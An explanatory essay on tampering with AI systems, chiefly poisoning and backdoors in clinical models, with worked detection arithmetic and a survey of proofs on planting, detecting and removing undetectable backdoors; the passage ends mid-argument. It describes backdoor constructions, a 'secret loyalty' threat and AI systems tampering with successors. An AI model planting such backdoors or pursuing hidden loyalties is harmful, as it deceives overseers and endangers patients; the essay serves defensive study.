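# Tampering with AI systems and why it can do more harm than an outage

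## What tampering with an AI system is, and how it differs from an outage

Tampering with an AI system means making unauthorized changes to its data, code, settings, hardware or weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds). In an outage, the system does not work when people need it. Tampering can cause an outage, but it can also leave the system running but giving wrong results, and the people who depend on it may have no reason to suspect a problem.

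Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to look for cancer on chest scans. If the model stops working, the radiologists notice quickly because no results arrive, and they read the scans unaided, more slowly, until the supplier restores the service. If someone alters the model instead, it might still process every scan and do well on most of them, but miss early tumours in one group of patients, such as women under 50. The results would still arrive on time and look normal. Each missed tumour would be a silent error, which is a wrong output from a system that appears to be working normally.

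Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe a similar case, though a hypothetical one. During routine work, an insider slips about 250 altered images into a training set of a million, or 0.025%. The finished model then misses early lung cancers more often in certain groups. This looks like the disparities in care that doctors already know about, so nobody raises an alarm, and a review of past cases finds the problem only years later. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is a judgement rather than a measurement.

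The central step works in the laboratory. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) took a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays and relabelled pneumonia cases from one sex or age group as healthy before training. The resulting models missed more pneumonia in that group, while overall performance held up. The bias, which they call "undetectable", is undetectable only to someone who looks at just the overall score. They measured it by testing each group separately on correctly labelled X-rays.

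An overall score can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. If a group makes up 5% of the patients with cancer, and sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to 50%, sensitivity across all patients falls only from 90% to 88%. If the group made up half the patients, the same fall would lower the overall figure to 70%, and somebody would probably notice.

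### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify computer security problems under three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a system's data, so someone who extracts patient data from a medical model breaches it. Integrity means that data, code and models are as their owners intended, with no unauthorised change. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Tampering is by definition a breach of integrity, and an outage is a loss of availability.

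Research on attacks uses slightly different categories. The current reference for its vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a poisoning attack as one that interferes with a model during training. Data poisoning puts false or malicious examples into the training data, and model poisoning alters the model's parameters directly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The trigger (NIST's term is "backdoor pattern") is the feature of an input that activates the backdoor. Some researchers use "trojan" to mean much the same as "backdoor".

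Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve, whereas the definition of tampering above depends on what the attacker changed. The difference matters when poisoning makes a model generally unreliable. In 2008, researchers showed that they could ruin a spam filter by training it on spam padded with words from ordinary mail, after which it blocked legitimate messages too. NIST classifies this as an availability attack because it effectively stops people from using the filter, but it is also tampering because the attacker changed the filter.

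NIST's categories are still useful because they roughly track how visible the damage is. Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the example of a traffic-sign model that an attacker has made worse only at recognizing stop signs. Stop signs make up a small fraction of the test images, so the test is much less likely to reveal the attack.

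Evasion attacks, a large family, are not tampering, because the attacker leaves the system unchanged and crafts an input that fools it. A backdoor needs both a change to the model and, later, an input that contains the trigger.

### Where a change can enter

A training pipeline is the chain of data collection, software, computers and checks that produces a model. Much of it usually belongs to other people. An AI system's supply chain is the outside software, data, models and hardware it is built on.

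Tampering can start with the training data. False labels can teach a model to overlook disease in one group, as in the X-ray experiment. They do not necessarily stand out, because datasets can contain many wrong labels without any attack. Berghoff and colleagues cite work that found as many as 30% of labels wrong in some datasets with no attacker involved. Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the labels from whatever features help, so if every image with a certain mark is labelled "healthy", the model learns to rely on the mark. Ordinary images almost never contain the mark, so the backdoor does not reduce accuracy on them and ordinary tests do not reveal it.

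Attackers can also tamper with training code and libraries. Developers rarely write all of their own software, and an attacker who alters a shared library or the settings of the training run can produce a compromised model from clean data, so an audit of the data would find nothing. Weakening the filters and tests that are supposed to catch bad data lets poisoned data through.

An attacker who can write to the file that stores a trained model's weights can retrain the model on a few crafted examples, without the original data, or replace the file. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), rates most direct changes to weights as easy to spot but singles out replacing the whole file as a concern. Crude damage, such as random noise added to the weights, causes a sudden drop in performance that developers can see by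 comparing the model with saved copies, but a competent replacement may not. Developers who start from someone else's model also inherit any tampering with it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived the buyer's further training.

Changing an AI system's deployment settings can do harm even if the weights stay the same. A scan-reading model typically gives each scan a score, and the hospital's software flags scans above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the system miss more tumours. The equivalent in a chatbot is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's request. Compression is a less obvious case. Researchers have built language models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when a user converts them to a smaller format.

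The hardware and operating system are at the bottom. An attacker there can alter the model's inputs or outputs without touching the model itself. Ordinary software has this problem too, but Berghoff and colleagues think such attacks can be harder to notice with AI, because nobody has an independent account of how the model reaches its outputs.

### Why a trained model is harder to inspect than a program

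Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions. Someone can hide malicious lines in a large program, and reviewers do miss them, but once somebody suspects a line, a competent reader can work out what it does. With a neural network, the developer chooses the data, the structure and the training method, and the training run sets the weights, which are numbers. No single weight corresponds to a rule such as "ignore this tumour". ResNet-152, an image model from the 2010s, has about 60 million weights, and the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more.

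Testing every input is not feasible either. Berghoff and colleagues consider a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value. Such an image has 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, so the model could receive 2 to the power of 1,204,224 different images. Any test set covers a vanishingly small part of that space. Developers sensibly choose test images that resemble real use, but a backdoor stays inactive on those images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where a backdoored model behaves normally on clean images, so the backdoor is hard to find with ordinary accuracy checks.

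Researchers have developed ways to search a model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020, before this work, that people could essentially detect such attacks only from a model's wrong behaviour, which now looks too strong. Vassilev and colleagues still warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source code.

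Comparing cryptographic hashes can reveal changes to a model's weights, as it can for any other file. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Matching hashes can therefore show that the model in the hospital is the one the supplier released. But the hashes will also match if the model was poisoned during training, before its release. Ruling that out requires provenance, a verifiable record of where a model, dataset or program came from and what was done to it.

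### Do companies have enough reason to protect integrity?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives lead AI providers to protect availability but neglect integrity. An outage directly cuts a provider's revenue and damages its customer relationships, so providers invest in reliability on their own. Confidentiality gets some attention; the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne think industry and government give integrity too little attention, and that firms are reluctant to adopt many of the measures that would protect it because they slow engineers down. The two grant that companies also have reputational reasons to avoid integrity failures.

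The argument is strongest where customers cannot tell a tampered model from a sound one. Customers notice an outage the same day and can take their business elsewhere, but they cannot reward the supplier that guards more carefully against tampering if they cannot see the difference. Reputation affects their choice only after somebody finds the fault. This argument is based on incentives, not on data about what firms spend. Banerjee and Aarne also overstate the gap somewhat when they write that no framework maps the threats to integrity. The NIST taxonomy maps many of them, though it sets no security levels for companies to meet.

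They are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models and US national security, so their argument needs some care when applied to a hospital. Because it answers to medical regulators, a maker of scan-reading software has an incentive to prevent tampering, and a chatbot company may not. But that incentive may not help much, because the approval process for clinical AI rarely requires tests against deliberate attack, according to Abtahi and colleagues.

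Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion they discuss is a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions, because it shows up everywhere. A backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive throughout testing. In the long run, they worry most about a "secret loyalty", where a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this, but might soon have them.

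They think sabotage is fairly easy to catch with performance monitoring and benchmarks. That is reasonable for a model that has become worse at everything, but not for the hospital model in the opening example. That model is worse at its job, and so sabotaged, but its overall score would barely move. Banerjee concedes in a companion post that some attacks may hurt real-world performance without hurting benchmark results. How easy tampering is to detect therefore seems to depend more on how broad the damage is than on whether it counts as sabotage or subversion.

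### The case for putting outages first

There is also a serious argument that outages do more harm than tampering. They are common because they need no attacker, only a faulty update or a failed disk. They immediately harm everyone relying on the system, for example by delaying care in a hospital.

Most intruders, on this view, want money, or the passwords and keys that lead to it. A ransomware gang locks a hospital's files because the hospital cannot work without them and may pay to get them back. The gang needs its victim to notice the attack, so a silent error in a tumour detector would earn it nothing. Banerjee and Aarne largely accept this. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely attackers because tampering with a model takes more skill than ransomware or data theft and pays less. They also consider a fraud that biases the models traders use and bets on the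 result, but judge it too uncertain to be worthwhile. That leaves states, insiders and terrorists, along with AI systems that might one day tamper with their own successors.

Ordinary software security also addresses much of the risk of tampering already. Berghoff and colleagues describe many of the weaknesses of AI systems as variants of general IT problems. To interfere with a training run or a finished model, an attacker generally needs deep access to the developer's systems, which access controls, logging and staff vetting are meant to prevent. Someone with that access could also steal the data or shut everything down, so a defender who keeps intruders out prevents all of these attacks.

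The exception is poisoning data that a developer collects from outside, which requires no break-in. Banerjee calls the evidence mixed on whether poisoning the public data used in early training can do significant harm. Attackers cannot control whether their material survives filtering, and later training may remove its effects. He also thinks backdoors in general are limited. Testing before release would quite plausibly reveal a backdoor that activates in many contexts, while one triggered by an obscure phrase can have an effect only where that phrase appears.

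If all this is right, a hospital with a fixed budget should pay for backup systems and network security before it worries about protecting the weights of its AI models. But if Banerjee and Aarne are right, spending the budget this way leaves the hospital exposed to errors that its backups will preserve. The two sides mostly agree that tampering is possible, but they disagree about how often it happens, how long its effects stay hidden and how the harm compares with that of an outage. Both positions have to be judged on the evidence about those questions.

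## A worked calculation of the harm from an unnoticed error

How much harm a silent error does depends heavily on how long it goes on. As a formula:

extra harm = affected decisions per day × added error rate × harm per error × days until discovery and repair

The same formula applies to an outage if we take the added error rate to be whatever people lose by working without the system. The last term is then almost all repair, while much of it can be discovery when the error is silent.

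In this example, a hospital's model reads 1,000 scans a day. Ten of them show a cancer, and the model's sensitivity is 90%, so it misses one cancer a day without any tampering. These numbers, and any later ones without a source, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The unit of harm is one missed cancer. For now, no radiologist checks the scans that the model classifies as normal, and repair is immediate once somebody finds the fault.

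Suppose an attacker lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80% for everyone. This broad fault affects ten decisions a day and raises the error rate by 0.1, so it causes one extra miss a day. Now suppose sensitivity falls to 80% only in a group that has 5% of the cancers. This narrow fault causes one extra miss every 20 days and lowers overall sensitivity only to 89.5%.

### How many cancers it takes to see the change

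The hospital has to estimate sensitivity from patients who turn out to have cancer, and the estimate is noisy. An untouched model will quite often find only eight of the day's ten cancers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat the question as a formal hypothesis test with known error rates. The standard formula for the number of confirmed cancers such a test needs is:

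n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the normal sensitivity and p₁ the lowered one. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the same formula to plan a trial of eye-scan software in *The Validation of Deep Learning-Based Grading Model for Diabetic Retinopathy*, and found that they needed 580 diseased images to tell a sensitivity of 89% from one of 85%.

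For the broad fault, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² ÷ 0.1², or about 86 cancers, which the hospital sees in 9 days. For the narrow fault with all patients pooled, the denominator shrinks from 0.1² to 0.005², and the test needs about 28,600 cancers, which take 7.8 years to collect. If the hospital tracks the affected group separately, the fall is ten points again and 86 cancers are enough, but the group supplies only one every two days, so the test takes 172 days.

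Because the denominator is squared, halving the drop in sensitivity halves the daily harm but roughly quadruples the time to detection, so the total number of extra misses roughly doubles. The broad fault causes about 9 extra misses before detection, and the narrow one, with patients pooled, causes about 143. A busier hospital would detect the fault sooner but miss more cancers per day until then, so the total would be the same.

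The assumed figures are realistic for breast screening, except that the assumed hospital is large. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 mammograms taken over seven months at one US institution. It reports 205 cancers, or 8.4 per 1,000 mammograms, and an AI sensitivity of 90% to 92% at the lower of the tool's two alert levels. At 205 cancers every seven months, it would take about three months to collect 86 cancers and about 80 years to collect 28,600.

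Monitoring in the example is also better than in most hospitals. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. One informatics officer interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier, and that the first improvement was a yearly check.

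A hospital can check a model's sensitivity after each batch of mammograms instead of waiting for a fixed number of cancers. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used a control chart, which keeps a running sum of how far each batch's sensitivity departs from the usual level and raises an alarm when the sum gets too large. In a simulation with batches of 1,000 mammograms, the chart detected a lasting fall quickly and with few false alarms. But the researchers created the fall by sharply increasing the share of patients from groups in which the model did badly, and they had the correct answers available. In the example in this section, a day's sensitivity rests on ten cancers and varies by nine or ten points through chance alone. A chart could catch the broad fault early, but the narrow fault changes the pooled sensitivity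 by only half a point, far less than the daily variation.

### Choosing which groups to track

Tracking a group separately cuts the 7.8 years to less than six months only if somebody has picked the right group. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) notes that comparing results by recorded attributes such as sex exposes a disparity only if those attributes reflect its cause, and they often do not. An attacker could choose a group that the hospital does not record, such as patients scanned with a particular protocol. Software can search for unrecorded groups with unusual results, but *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that such groups by definition lack the labels needed to confirm them.

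If the hospital tracks 20 groups with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect about one false alarm per round of tests. If it tightens each test to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%, it needs about 155 cancers per group instead of 86, and the wait grows from 172 days to 310.

Real patient groups are often too small for this kind of calculation. In Ambinder and colleagues' data, patients with a biopsy clip, a small marker left in the breast, had 20 cancers between them. The AI flagged 18, a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 69.9% to 97.2%, so the data were also consistent with a true sensitivity of 80%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that a fairness check needs 150 to 200 cancers per group, which requires 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their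 data, covering about two months at two British screening services, included 73 cancers in total.

### Waiting for missed cancers to come to light

So far the calculation has assumed that the hospital learns at once which patients have cancer. If the model misses a tumour and nobody else reads the scan, the hospital learns of it only when the patient finds a lump or has another test. Adding a year for this delay gives the totals below.

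| | Extra misses per day | Days to collect enough cancers | Extra misses by then | Extra misses after a further year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad fault | 1 | 9 | 9 | 374 |
| Narrow fault, patients pooled | 0.05 | 2,860 | 143 | 161 |
| Narrow fault, group tracked separately | 0.05 | 172 | 9 | 27 |

The delay accounts for nearly all the harm from the broad fault. The narrow fault lasts about 18 months in all, even when the group is tracked separately. This is longer than the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues guessed for poisoned hospital AI.

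A year is a reasonable assumption for how long an error in cancer screening could go unnoticed. Ambinder and colleagues found 18 cancers that screening had missed. The median time to diagnosis was 239 days, but they counted only cancers diagnosed within a year. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 British women for 39 months, because Britain screens every three years. Of the 2,001 cancers, 1,125 were found only after the original screening round. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at screening and 54.1% for all cancers, so a hospital that counted only those found at screening would greatly overestimate it.

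Late cancers are also an unreliable sign of error, since some tumours were not visible on the earlier scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 cancers that had appeared between screenings and judged 17% to be plain misses and 41% to have been undetectable at the time. This uncertainty would make the error take even longer to notice.

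Outside screening, patients' outcomes can be known much sooner. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. The outcome was typically known within 1 to 3 days for a model predicting transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, and 2 to 8 weeks for a model that supported specialist diagnosis. With a three-day delay, the broad fault in the scan example would cause about 12 extra misses instead of 374. But for the leukaemia model described in *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, outcomes take two years to be known.

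Kopanitsa calls the resulting gap in oversight a "governance failure due to outcome-label latency". The four systems got worse with no change to the models themselves, so a hospital that detects a fall in performance still has to work out whether anyone caused it. Missing or late input data often gave early warning, but watching for it would not help much against altered weights, because the inputs stay the same.

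Sometimes no one ever learns the true answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that a clinical model's advice can change the outcome used to check the model. If a sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Hospitals can instead monitor measures that don't require a diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues tracked the recall rate, the share of women the AI would call back for more tests, and found within about two weeks that their AI was flagging too many women. The recall rate is much less useful for detecting missed cancers. At a recall rate of 6.5%, the model in the example flags 65 scans a day, and the broad fault reduces this to 64. Confirming that drop would take about 475 days, longer than waiting for the missed cancers themselves to be diagnosed.

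### Comparison with an outage

Suppose the model is down for five days and doctors read the scans unaided with 85% sensitivity. They miss 1.5 cancers a day instead of one, or 2.5 more over the five days. Patients also wait longer for results, which matters little for routine screening but could matter a great deal for a suspected stroke.

Either fault does far more harm than the outage. The outage would have to last 54 days to match even the narrow fault with separate tracking, and about two years to match the broad one. The outage is worse only if the hospital finds the broad fault within two and a half days, or the narrow one within 50 days.

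This holds for a single event of each kind. Five-day outages do more total harm than the narrow fault with separate tracking if they happen more than about 11 times as often. To do more total harm than the broad fault, they would have to happen about 150 times as often. Nobody can calculate which does more harm in total without knowing how common tampering is.

The result can reverse if a doctor independently reads every scan. Suppose the doctor's sensitivity is 85%, the hospital follows up whatever either reader finds, and their errors are unrelated. Without a fault, both readers miss the same cancer about once a week, and the broad fault adds only 0.15 misses a day. The hospital can also use the doctor's findings to check the model promptly. If biopsies take three weeks, it can detect the broad fault in about a month, after about 5 extra misses. The narrow fault causes about 2 extra misses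 if the hospital tracks patient groups separately and 25 if it doesn't. A five-day outage, which leaves the doctor reading alone, causes nearly 7, which is more than either fault causes with separate tracking.

That is the favourable version, because faint tumours are hard for people and models alike, so their errors will overlap. A doctor who sees the model's answer before deciding is not an independent reader either, and may simply agree with it. British breast screening requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues propose replacing one of them with AI. Where AI reports normal scans by itself, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. In the example, re-reading a tenth of the scans called normal would expose the broad fault in about four months, without waiting for patients to fall ill.

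An outage that takes down the whole hospital can do more harm than one that stops a single model. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, found that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% among Medicare patients already admitted when a ransomware attack began. If 400 such patients were in the hospital and 3% of them would ordinarily have died there, that is 4 or 5 extra deaths. To compare this with missed cancers, suppose one miss in ten leads to a death that earlier detection would have prevented. The narrow fault then causes about 3 deaths with separate tracking, which is fewer than the ransomware attack, and about 16 with patients pooled. The broad fault causes about 37.

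A backdoor can be triggered too rarely for any statistical test to detect. If an attacker uses a backdoor to hide one patient's cancer each year, overall sensitivity falls by about 0.02 percentage points, and the test would need nearly 3,200 years of data to show the drop. Over five years, the backdoor would cause 4 or 5 extra misses, which is more than one five-day outage would cause but fewer than two would. By this measure it is a minor problem, though a serious one for the patients if the attacker chose them.

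## Mathematical results on hiding, finding and removing tampering

A hospital that cannot find a rarely used backdoor from its results might do better to examine the model itself. Computer scientists have studied three ways to do this: detecting, reconstructing and removing backdoors. Detecting a backdoor means telling whether a model contains one. Reconstructing it means working out the rule for which inputs trigger it. Removing it means making the model safe to use, which may be possible without knowing whether it had one. Since 2022, researchers have proved that each is possible in some settings and that some are impossible in others. Most of the impossibility proofs assume, as cryptography does, that certain calculations would take any computer far too long.

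### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company, but a dishonest company could still build in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, and then sell that service to applicants.

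In their definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can switch the model's answer on any input by making a small change to that input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the attacker's model from one that an honest trainer would produce. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, since measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

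A digital signature scheme is enough to hide a backdoor if the bank can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers, which researchers call black-box access. Only the holder of a private key can sign messages, but anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add a signature check that runs alongside the model's normal calculation and overrides the answer when an input contains a valid signature. An input created without the attacker's help has practically no chance of containing one, so the bank could query the model for years without finding an input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

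This works for any kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs does not help anyone make new ones, because making one would require forging a signature. The weakness is that the signature check is in the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who inspects them can easily find it.

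The stronger result covers white-box access, where the defender has the model's weights, structure and training data. It applies to models built on random features. Such a model first measures each input in many random ways, and training sets only how much each measurement counts. In the best-known version, random Fourier features, each measurement is a random weighted sum of the input's values passed through a cosine function. The model adds up the measurements and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total.

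Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can replace the training algorithm's random numbers with others that look just as random but have a hidden relationship to a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts every wave by about half a cycle, so every measurement changes sign and the answer flips. The attacker otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data, so an audit of the data and the training code would find nothing wrong.

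To detect the pattern, a defender would have to solve a version of a problem called learning with errors. The original problem is to recover a secret from many equations, each slightly wrong. School algebra would work if the equations were exact, but each step makes the errors larger until they hide the secret. A fast solution to the version used here would give a fast quantum method for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe finding such vectors is infeasible in the worst case, even for quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. This backdoor relies on a different assumption, that nobody can efficiently find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

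They conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. The proof supports this for every kind of model when the user can only query it. For users who have the weights, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. In most modern networks, training changes the weights in every layer, so an attacker has no simple distribution to imitate.

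The random-feature backdoor is practical to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with ordinary numerical software and found no detectable difference from clean models. But the backdoor gives the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

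Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem and extend the proof to some deep networks. Their backdoor works the other way round, by making the model process two very different inputs in almost the same way. Honestly trained models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but under a lattice assumption nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker knows one pair because they choose the difference between the two inputs beforehand and fit the random first layer to it. Even a defender with unlimited computing power could tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one only slightly better than by guessing.

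The proof requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is random, shrinks the input to fewer numbers and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The evidence is weaker for the image models that people use in practice. Eggen and colleagues put backdoors into two standard designs, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, and tested them on data that included biomedical images. They conjecture, but do not prove, that these backdoors are undetectable. They also criticise a preprint by Choudhary and colleagues that offers a proof for pre-trained image models. Its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, rather than with the original.

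In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might be able to tell that someone has altered the model and still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

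Kalavasis and colleagues proved a stronger result for neural networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour the scrambled version came from. It is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the construction requires even untampered models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models do not.

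### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who watches a model in use has an easier job than one who inspects it beforehand. They need to decide only whether the input in front of them is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution from which inputs come.
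2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, ε.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random in step 2. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the original and altered models mirror images of each other, and the defender could not tell which was which. Real attackers usually do choose their triggers, so this condition favours the defender.

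A defender with unlimited computing time can win by training new models to compare with the suspect one. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model's answers and trains a new model on them. The altered answers are so rare that the sample probably contains none, so the new model tends to predict the original model's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new models on the input being checked. If the result differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

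This works almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of models, and no method works that reliably otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors with extremely rare triggers.

With limited computing time, the same method works for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow a defence that needs much less computation. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000 reaches a depth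 of 20.

Now suppose the attacker can change the answer on at most one input in a trillion. Changing the answer at a shallow leaf would affect too many other inputs, so the attacker has to put the trigger on a deep leaf, unless it was already on one in the original tree, which is equally unlikely. The defender can then reject any input that takes 20 or more questions.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for every class of functions. Their counterexample is the class of polynomial-size circuits, which can compute almost anything a practical program can. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker scrambles both the original and the altered program, and an efficient defender can then do barely better than guessing. The attacker must be able to write the program directly, and the proof does not show that ordinary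 training would produce such a model.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor cannot rely on a little more training to destroy it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method.

A client could instead demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the client would have to supply them. Even then, the proof helps only clients who know what procedure they want, so it does much less for a hospital that is buying the supplier's expertise.

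Another possibility is to make several copies of each input, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This protects against changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker with a particular input in mind can also corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so averaging those answers will not help.

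One proposed defense is to query the model far from the suspicious input. This is like washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there were none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around so that 100 becomes 0 and −15 becomes 85, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 27 + 35, a user picks a random number, say 50, and asks for 27 + 50 and 35 − 50. The program should return 77 and 85. The user then asks it to add those, which should give 62. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the correct result soon becomes the majority answer. The user never asks for 27 + 35 directly, so they don't find out whether the program gets it wrong.

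The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the results. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on nearly all such inputs, so the attacker can spoil only a few of the estimates.

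This method needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many labelled examples as there are input values. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. With 100 input values, the simplest version requires the model's usual error to be at most 1/2,000 of the error the defender will accept in the final answer. The method also works for polynomials, but the magnification grows very quickly with the polynomial's degree.

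For some yes-or-no questions, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The method breaks the suspect model's behaviour into simple components, lists the large ones and re-estimates their sizes from fresh labelled data. If the true function consists only of large components, every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, so the attacker's choices do not affect the result. The method works for functions such as shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs.

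These guarantees hold only if the suspect model is accurate on average, the true answers are close to one of these simple functions, and the inputs are uniformly distributed. The defender can test the first condition efficiently but generally has to assume the second. Chest scans look nothing like uniformly random pixels, so the guarantees do not extend to the hospital's tumour detector. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can be efficient for every problem. If the true answers have no structure, removing a backdoor through queries takes about as much data as training a new model, so the defender could train a new one instead.

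### Reconstructing a rule installed by poisoned labels

An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power than one who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether such an attacker could still install a trigger rule that nobody else can reconstruct. Kaneko proves that they cannot if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The argument is short:

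1. The attacker labels a set of inputs according to a secret rule, as triggers or non-triggers. Training receives no other information about the rule.
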